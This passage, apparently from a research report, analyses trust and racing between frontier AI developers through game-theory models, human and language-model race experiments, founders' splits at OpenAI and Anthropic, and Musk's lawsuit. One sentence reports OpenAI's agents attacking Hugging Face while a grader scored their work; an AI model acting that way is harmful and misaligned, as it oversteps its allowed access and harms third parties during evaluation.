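Pacing also depends on where the firms start. Two firms that are level with each other but well ahead of safety may do worse by waiting for safety to catch up than by racing on. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, waiting becomes the worse choice once they are about 0.06 units of capability past the safety line, a distance that a joint race covers in about 0.12 units of time. The real window for pacing probably closes more slowly, because a constant hazard assumes that getting further ahead of safety adds no danger. Even so, firms that trust each other completely can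 still end up racing if they are already too far past the safety line.

Faster safety work can partly substitute for trust. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a constant hazard of 0.9 moves from the middle region to the region where racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also find that more patient firms pace more readily when the hazard grows with distance. But they take *g* as given, while developers do much of the safety research themselves. Their model leaves out that a developer can speed itself up and lower *g* by moving staff from safety to capabilities.

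### The cost of seeing a rival late

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's speed at once. Real developers see the models their rivals release, but learn much less about those still in development. The monitoring lag is the time between a rival's change of conduct and when others can see it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L*, during which a new capability stays hidden. The capability also earns no profit and causes no risk until the firm deploys it.

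When the hazard is in the middle region, the threat of a race sustains pacing. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and otherwise races for good. A firm that cheats can race for *L* units of time before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps because both firms race at the same speed from then on.

The paper gives a general formula for what the cheat earns. With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, it works out as

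*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4*L*)

Pacing together is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If the rival notices cheating at once (*L* = 0), the cheat earns 0.3448, the same as in an open race. If the rival never notices, the cheat earns 0.4167. Cheating and pacing earn the same at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can hold only at shorter lags. At 0.61, the cheat has a lead of about 0.3 units of capability, which makes its profits about 36 percent higher than if the two had raced level.

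A unit of time in the model is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. With α = 2, a unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by about 7.4 if its rival stands still. If gaining that unit took a year, 0.61 would be a little over seven months. But at a discount rate of 3, the firm would then value a dollar a year away at five cents, which is far too impatient for a real company. The example shows how the lag, the hazard and the gain from cheating trade off against each other, but not how many months of secrecy the AI industry could withstand.

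The tolerable lag is very sensitive to the hazard, as the same formula shows:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | Any lag |

Two developers that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how closely they need to watch each other. A developer that thinks the hazard is 0.6 needs to see its rival's moves about seven times as fast as one that thinks it is 0.9. Each may find the other's demands unreasonable even if both are acting in good faith.

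Short lags make pacing possible but don't guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, so firms will pace only if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside inspectors could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while a grader was still scoring their work, so a system can do damage before anyone sells it. A hidden model can also speed up the research that produces the next one, so a developer that cheats might keep extending its lead even after its rival responds.

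### When faster news makes stopping harder

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that quicker monitoring can make cooperation worse before it makes it better. In that model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Two sensible firms could agree to stop on the same date. But if monitoring is quick, each firm loses little by racing on until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

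Faster news, by contrast, makes stopping first more attractive, because the firm that stops first loses less when its rival finds out sooner. In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If the average lag is more than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can still stop together. If it is between about 2.3 and 0.56, they always race to disaster. Stopping first is worth the risk only when the lag is below about 0.56. Cutting the lag from 3 units to 1 would therefore do harm, and cutting it again to 0.5 would undo that harm.

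The trap is weaker if a company can resume after a pause, because it then loses only a few weeks, not the whole race, if its rivals fail to match the delay. Companies that have agreed on a start date for a delay can also reduce the temptation to wait for others to go first by letting each other see, on that day, that the delay has begun.

Fudenberg and Koh also describe a case in which more danger prolongs a race. If the risk persists after everyone stops, a firm that already faces severe danger has little future profit to protect, so slightly more danger barely deters it. Such a firm's only reason to stop is the growth of the risk relative to its current level.

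### When knowing more about rivals adds to the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a gloomier conclusion about information with a simpler model. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and makes a single choice of safety level, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.

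The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how bad it is for a team if another team wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes enmity by comparing a rival's victory with a disaster. At *e* = 1 the two are equally bad, and at *e* = 0 a team is equally happy whether it or a rival wins.

The two-team case shows how this drives safety down. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, which is its chance of winning without a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The follower will overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, that limit is only 0.2, and the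 chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can be fully safe.

Information here means what teams know about capability before they choose a safety level. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of the races end in disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so two thirds of the races end in disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, teams that know neither capability are fully safe, but teams that know both have a disaster about 42 percent of the time.

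A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut to safety could decide the race, while the same cut has only a modest chance of changing the result for a team that doesn't know where anyone stands. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* adds that having more teams also raises the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

Enmity increases a developer's exposure whether or not it thinks its rival is honest. A developer might fully believe a competitor's promise to go slowly and still fear that competitor winning, because it thinks the competitor would handle powerful AI badly. It would then lose more from being overtaken, so its trust threshold would be higher.

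The two models differ on the effect of information mainly because teams can use it differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses once, so it can use what it learns only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the rival knows this in advance. The prizes also differ. In the older model one team takes everything, while in the newer one both firms earn profits throughout, and a firm that is slightly behind still has a good business to protect.

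The AI industry currently looks more like the newer model. Several companies have stayed within months of each other while selling products, and each has had time to react to the others. But a company's conduct depends on what it expects. A developer that thinks the first company to automate AI research will win outright should expect no later rounds, and learning that a rival is close could make it cut corners, as in the older model. Openness about how careful rivals are being probably helps in either case, but openness about how close they are to winning could be harmful if one company can win outright.

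### People playing the race

The models describe firms that calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people play instead. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. After each round, they saw what their opponent had done. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 0.2 chance of being the last.

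The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, also risked losing everything, in proportion to the share of their moves that were unsafe. Domingos and Han set this risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always played unsafe.

Their payoffs can be used to calculate how much trust a player would need if the only plans were to play safe throughout or unsafe throughout. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, playing unsafe earns more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players can expect more than two safe ones (about 61 points each against 59), so trust doesn't matter. At 60 and 90 percent the game is a stag hunt, but the amount of trust needed is very different at each. The last column gives the average share of unsafe moves from the second round on, among the 338 people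 in the main analysis.

| Maximum risk | Trust threshold | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | No level is enough | 64.0 percent |
| 60 percent | 68 percent | 55.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 3 percent | 56.4 percent |

Between the last two groups the required trust falls from 68 percent to 3 percent, but behaviour hardly changes. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people play more safely, but it didn't. They added the 10 percent group later. Its players were less careful than the others, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and risk appetite.

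Players could also use plans other than the two in the calculation. Always playing safe is never stable in this game, because a rival can play unsafe once, then copy its opponent's safe moves, and win by half a step at almost no risk. Even a little cheating can be enough when the winner takes nearly everything. Of the four plans Domingos and Han compare, only starting safe and then copying the rival is stable at a maximum risk of 90 percent.

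Players did seem to respond to each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just done so. But this result came from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had failed. In the planned type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may reflect that some pairs were more aggressive from the start.

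The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just played safe, being ahead made a player less likely to turn unsafe, and being behind made it more likely. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's opening move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that companies race because they fear falling behind, though that explanation is plausible.

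### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, ran the same game with language models as the players. They compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human data over the first five rounds. People played unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

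Each model kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while people's behaviour covered almost the whole range. Similar averages could also come from different habits. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, the model's share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third.

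Instructions had an even larger effect. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as bold instead of cautious raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding rivals had no steady effect in races with three, four and five players, though the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players. If a company asked a language model whether to race, the answer would probably reflect the wording of the question more than anything about the company's rivals.

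### What the games can say about firms

The human experiment is better evidence about companies, but only on the narrow point that people can fail to cooperate even when the payoffs require very little trust and every move is immediately visible. Yoder and Haynes found a similar reluctance among students in a different game. So a developer shouldn't assume that a rival will hold back just because doing so is in the rival's interest according to a model.

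The game leaves out much of what a company would rely on. The players were strangers who couldn't talk, had no reputations to protect and could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. A developer has lawyers, investors and staff who may object, and it will face the same rivals next year. Domingos and Han also made the risk private, so a reckless winner hurt only itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ruins both firms, so each has a reason to care how its rival behaves. Players in the experiment lacked that reason and might have cooperated more if they'd had it.

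Neither experiment varied how long players waited to see each other's moves. Domingos and Han list monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the next things to test. A version with shared disasters and delayed news of the other player's moves would be much closer to the choice developers face.

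## What did the founding splits and staff departures do to trust?

The players in the race experiments were strangers, but many of the people who run AI companies are former colleagues. Musk and Altman started OpenAI together. Amodei was its research director before he left to found Anthropic. Two newer companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, also have founders who held senior jobs at OpenAI.

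These companies may have distrusted each other from the start, because their founders left after losing faith in a leader. They may also be unusually well placed to cooperate, because staff who once worked at a rival know how it makes decisions and whom to call. Which account is more accurate depends partly on why people left, and the evidence about that is uneven.

Emails from the time are the best evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines messages that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI with others that OpenAI published, and each side released what helped its case. Testimony came years later, from people with reputations and often fortunes at stake. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but Oakland Review of Books' *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (2026) recounts that Musk lost because he had sued too late,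 so the verdict doesn't show who told the truth.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he saw almost no way to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI's founders feared most. They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

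In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The next year Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. All three feared DeepMind winning, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and none of them complained that it had broken a promise.

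Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. By January 2018, Brockman described the Partnership on AI, a body meant for cooperation in the field, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

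The emails don't include DeepMind's side, and Altman was passing on a rumour, but they still show how readily a young company can see a rival's cooperative gesture as a competitive one. Brockman still put survival ahead of winning, as a player in a stag hunt would. In the same January email he wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

### Musk's departure

By mid-2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money to compete. Musk wanted more than half the equity, according to a message from Brockman. In September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

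A week later Sutskever and Brockman told him they didn't believe the second half of that sentence. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". They didn't have to think he was lying to doubt that he could hold himself to that intent later. Musk answered within ten minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

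Their email also told Altman that they hadn't been able to "fully trust your judgements", that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and that they weren't sure AGI was his main motivation. They admitted to hiding their own concerns. Two days later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who reported to Musk on the talks, wrote that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the pair and wanted ten days away to decide how far he could trust them. This mistrust arose among four people who had strong reasons to want the same project to succeed.

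Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and his stated reason was that OpenAI couldn't win. He wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that attaching it to Tesla was the only path with any hope. That December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at zero without drastic change. He founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had proved that forecast wrong.

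Musk and Altman described the split differently in court. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission to enrich themselves, and testified that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ AI Safety Chat With Musk*, 2026). He also said that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI by starting xAI and trying to poach OpenAI's staff (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

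The emails support Altman's account of the dispute over control. They partly support Musk's account of the nonprofit. In September 2017 he told the others either to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was enthusiastic about that structure. But Zilis told Musk in spring 2018 that Altman was planning to take investors with capped returns, and Altman sent Musk the draft announcement in March 2019. What Musk wrote as he left shows little sign that he felt betrayed over the company's structure.

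### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and announced Anthropic in 2021. They publicly gave safety as their reason. The fullest account of the split comes from Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, in a March 2026 article republished by To Vima. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They were recalling events from up to ten years earlier, at a time when the companies were fighting in public.

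Some of the disputes were clearly about AI policy. In 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and, eventually, governments. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

Other disputes were about promises. After Musk left, Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Altman agreed, but he had also told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job, as Amodei later learned. In 2020 Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in the executive, who said she knew nothing about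 it. Altman then denied having said it.

Much of the rest was ordinary office politics. Amodei felt that others took credit for his work, and he was angry that he hadn't been told about a meeting with Barack Obama. He and Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project. Brockman accused Daniela in a written review of inventing bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted it point by point. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition was explicitly about safety, though a research director may well want more power over a company in order to make it careful.

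Sutskever also thought Amodei had asked for too much. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his October 2025 testimony that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman should have rejected those conditions outright, though Sutskever said he didn't know them precisely. His view carries some weight because by 2023 he was no defender of Altman.

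A memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI, which Hagey describes, is a better record of his reasoning at the time. In it, he distinguished "market" companies, which do good by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was three quarters public good. He put OpenAI among the market companies, so his complaint was about OpenAI's purpose as well as its leadership. Anthropic has since become a very large market company itself, which has probably weakened that part of the quarrel.

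### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he was back within a week. Sutskever, a board member, had considered removing him for at least a year but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear.

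Helen Toner, another director, gave a similar account at the 2026 trial. She said the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). In a 2024 interview, she had said that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. The charge most relevant to safety was that Altman had lied to Murati about a company lawyer's opinion on the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever hadn't asked the lawyer, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review. He said he had come to see secondhand knowledge as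 a reason to investigate further, and he thought an inexperienced board of directors had rushed the process.

Murati didn't withdraw her complaints, though, and testified in 2026 that Altman had sown distrust among executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The summary attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Altman's critics and the company he runs therefore agree that trust had collapsed, but disagree about whether he deserved it.

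Sutskever changed sides within three days. He said he "deeply regrets" his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. At trial he explained that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed, and his belief about Altman's honesty doesn't seem to have changed.

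That weekend the board also talked to Anthropic. By Sutskever's account, Toner told the directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever couldn't identify, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. He didn't know which side had approached the other first.

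Toner disputes this. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote after the deposition came out that she "wasn't the one" who made the call happen and that the other directors hadn't supported a merger. We can safely say only that the call took place and that nothing came of it. Even so, OpenAI's board had just fired its chief executive and was talking to its closest rival about handing over the company, a step far beyond anything on the ladder of safety cooperation.

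The episode may also have made Altman's camp wary of anyone with friends at Anthropic. During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. The lawyer also raised an article Toner published in October 2023, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

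### The departures of 2024 and the start-ups that followed

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, saying publicly that he was confident it would build safe AGI under Altman and its other leaders. Under oath the following year, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. In that testimony he described the purpose of the company, Safe Superintelligence, as a new kind of research and said nothing about escaping Altman. At the 2026 trial, however, he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

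Neither statement was free of pressure. At the time of the farewell, OpenAI's exit papers meant departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped that term later that month after Vox exposed it. When Sutskever testified, he still held OpenAI shares, which he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman deserves more weight because it went against those interests.

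Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, left the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman recalls. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Leike went to Anthropic. This is the clearest case of a safety researcher publicly citing safety as the reason for leaving one frontier developer for another.

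Other departures fit the pattern less well. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's first researchers, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, and said he wasn't leaving for lack of support at OpenAI. He left Anthropic after about six months and joined Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati had founded after quitting OpenAI in September 2024. Outsiders can learn very little from polite explanations for leaving, however. Murati said when she quit that she wanted room for her own exploration, but in 2023 she had told staff that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, according to reporting by Karen Hao cited in Fortune (2025).

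### How many people move, and where

The splits involve a few dozen well-known people. For broader movement the most useful figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in a large database. In its 2025 report on tech talent, for every engineer who went from Anthropic to OpenAI, about eight went the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly eleven to one, again in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also measured how many new employees were still at each company two years after joining:

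| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 78 percent |
| OpenAI | 67 percent |
| Meta | 64 percent |

The ratios exaggerate how much people preferred Anthropic, because OpenAI and DeepMind had more engineers to lose. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, an eight-to-one flow would mean that an OpenAI engineer was a little under three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. The figures also don't record why people moved, and Anthropic was young and growing fast, which makes a company attractive whatever its rivals' leaders are like.

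Money explains some moves better than distrust does. In summer 2025 Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory, and Altman said it was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. On June 30 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced eleven hires. Going by the jobs he listed for them, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from a smaller start-up. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told his staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Nobody had broken an agreement about safety, but Chen's reaction resembles Altman's to DeepMind's rumoured counteroffers ten years earlier. Competition for staff can make rivals resent one another even when the people who move hold no grudge.

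### Did distrust of a leader become distrust of a company?

Anthropic's founding split from OpenAI clearly damaged trust, at least at the top. In his leaked memo about OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Amodei wrote that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". He was using what he had seen in his years at OpenAI to predict what the company would do. According to To Vima, he has also likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product.

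Amodei's experience of OpenAI may be out of date, though. OpenAI's main company had around 100 employees in March 2019, less than two years before he left. It is now far larger, with investors, government customers and several layers of management, and its conduct depends on many people he never worked with. A founder's memories are probably a good guide to a former boss's character but a poorer guide to whether the company will keep to a testing schedule.

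People who distrust the same leader don't necessarily trust each other. Sutskever wrote a memo accusing Altman of lying and a similar one criticising Brockman, but he still opposed a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over Altman's conduct. Musk distrusted DeepMind, then OpenAI, and founded a third company, xAI.

Altman offered a more charitable explanation in December 2023, when he said of his feud with Musk that disagreements get more contentious the closer people are to wanting the same thing (Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman sheds light on feud with Elon Musk*). This view is convenient for someone whom several colleagues had called dishonest, but the 2017 emails support it. All four men said they wanted safe AGI that no single person controlled, and they fell out over who could be relied on to deliver it.

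Splits also add rivals, which raises the trust that cooperation requires even if nobody leaves angry. Someone who starts a new company because they don't trust the existing ones therefore makes it harder for all of them to hold back together. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were the only frontier developers, each would need about 82 percent trust in each of the others, by the earlier calculation for independent rivals. With Anthropic and xAI added, each needs about 90 percent.

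### What former colleagues know about each other

Shared history also makes it easier for rivals to communicate. Anthropic's leaders were on a call with OpenAI's board within two days of Altman's removal, which would have been much less likely between strangers. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while at OpenAI, later moved to Anthropic. The two companies share much of their safety vocabulary, so they are less likely to misunderstand each other's promises to test or delay a model.

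The knowledge that staff carry between companies is unbalanced. If about eight engineers go from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who goes back, Anthropic learns much more about OpenAI than OpenAI learns about Anthropic. People who leave are also more likely to be unhappy than people who stay. Leike could tell his new colleagues how OpenAI had treated its safety team up to May 2024, but not whether it had improved since. Anthropic's view of OpenAI is therefore likely to be detailed but somewhat too negative.

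In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first rivals to publish tests of each other's models, which is the best evidence that a bitter split needn't prevent cooperation. Shared history may have helped, because researchers on both sides knew one another and agreed on what was worth testing. But people who care enough about safety to leave a company over it are also the most likely to want such tests, so concern about safety could have produced both the split and the cooperation. Testing is also one of the less demanding forms of cooperation. A company can do it with a rival whose chief executive it considers a liar, because it can check the results itself. A matched delay would be much harder, because Anthropic would have to rely on Altman's word about work it couldn't see, and its founders say they learned to doubt his word.

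## What do the lawsuits and public accusations show?

Most people at the frontier developers have never worked with Musk, Altman or Amodei. They learn what these men think of one another from court filings, leaked memos and posts on X. How much the accusations in them should lower their trust depends mainly on how freely rivals accuse each other.

### How far an accusation should move an observer

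An accusation is evidence against a company only to the extent that unreliable companies attract more accusations than reliable ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer's trust in a company starts at 0.6. Suppose rivals publicly accuse 80 percent of unreliable companies of bad faith, but also 60 percent of reliable ones, because accusing a competitor is easy and sometimes useful. An accusation would then lower the observer's trust only to about 0.53.

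Of 100 companies like this one, 60 are reliable, and 36 of those face an accusation. The other 40 are unreliable, and 32 of those face one. So 36 of the 68 accused companies are reliable. After hearing the accusation, the observer's trust should fall only from 0.60 to about 0.53.

With these numbers, the absence of an accusation is stronger evidence than an accusation. Rivals leave 24 reliable companies and 8 unreliable ones alone, so trust in a company that nobody has accused should rise from 0.6 to 0.75. If rivals were more careful and accused only 10 percent of reliable companies, an accusation would cut trust from 0.6 to about 0.16.

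If the same accuser repeated the same charge, trust would hardly change, but a second accuser who judged the company independently, and made accusations just as freely, would lower it to about 0.46.

A fall in trust from 0.60 to 0.53 changes a developer's behavior only if its trust threshold lies between the two. A developer with a threshold of 0.67 would have raced anyway, and one with a threshold of 0.50 would still hold back.

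### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024. He said they had promised him a nonprofit, taken his donations and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He also accused Microsoft, an early investor, of helping them. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts his donations at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), he wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust, and he wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure.

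OpenAI answered that advanced AI needs far more capital than a nonprofit can raise, and that Musk had himself supported commercial structures while he was there (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It also argued that he had sued too late, and it won on that defence.

Three claims went to trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding and abetting the breach. According to FindLaw, a plaintiff has three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. Counting back from the filing dates, The American Bazaar puts the cut-offs at August 5, 2021 for the trust claim, August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 14, 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk testified that he did not understand what OpenAI had become until 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was about to invest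 $10 billion.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that the statute of limitations barred the trust and enrichment claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the alleged breach of trust. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely.

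Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which his time to sue ran out is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the appeal court will probably consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have noticed the change. Even a successful appeal might therefore leave the main question open for years.

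Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but that doesn't justify his claim that there is "no question" that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. Gonzalez Rogers described the evidence as unclear when she sent the trust claim to a jury in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

OpenAI countersued Musk over what it called a "years-long harassment campaign", as The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reports. It also complained that Musk's $97.3 billion offer for the company in February 2025 was a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. In August 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the counterclaims to proceed and permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*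 (2025). At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't mean she believed OpenAI. The jury never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had tried to hire its staff away for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes.

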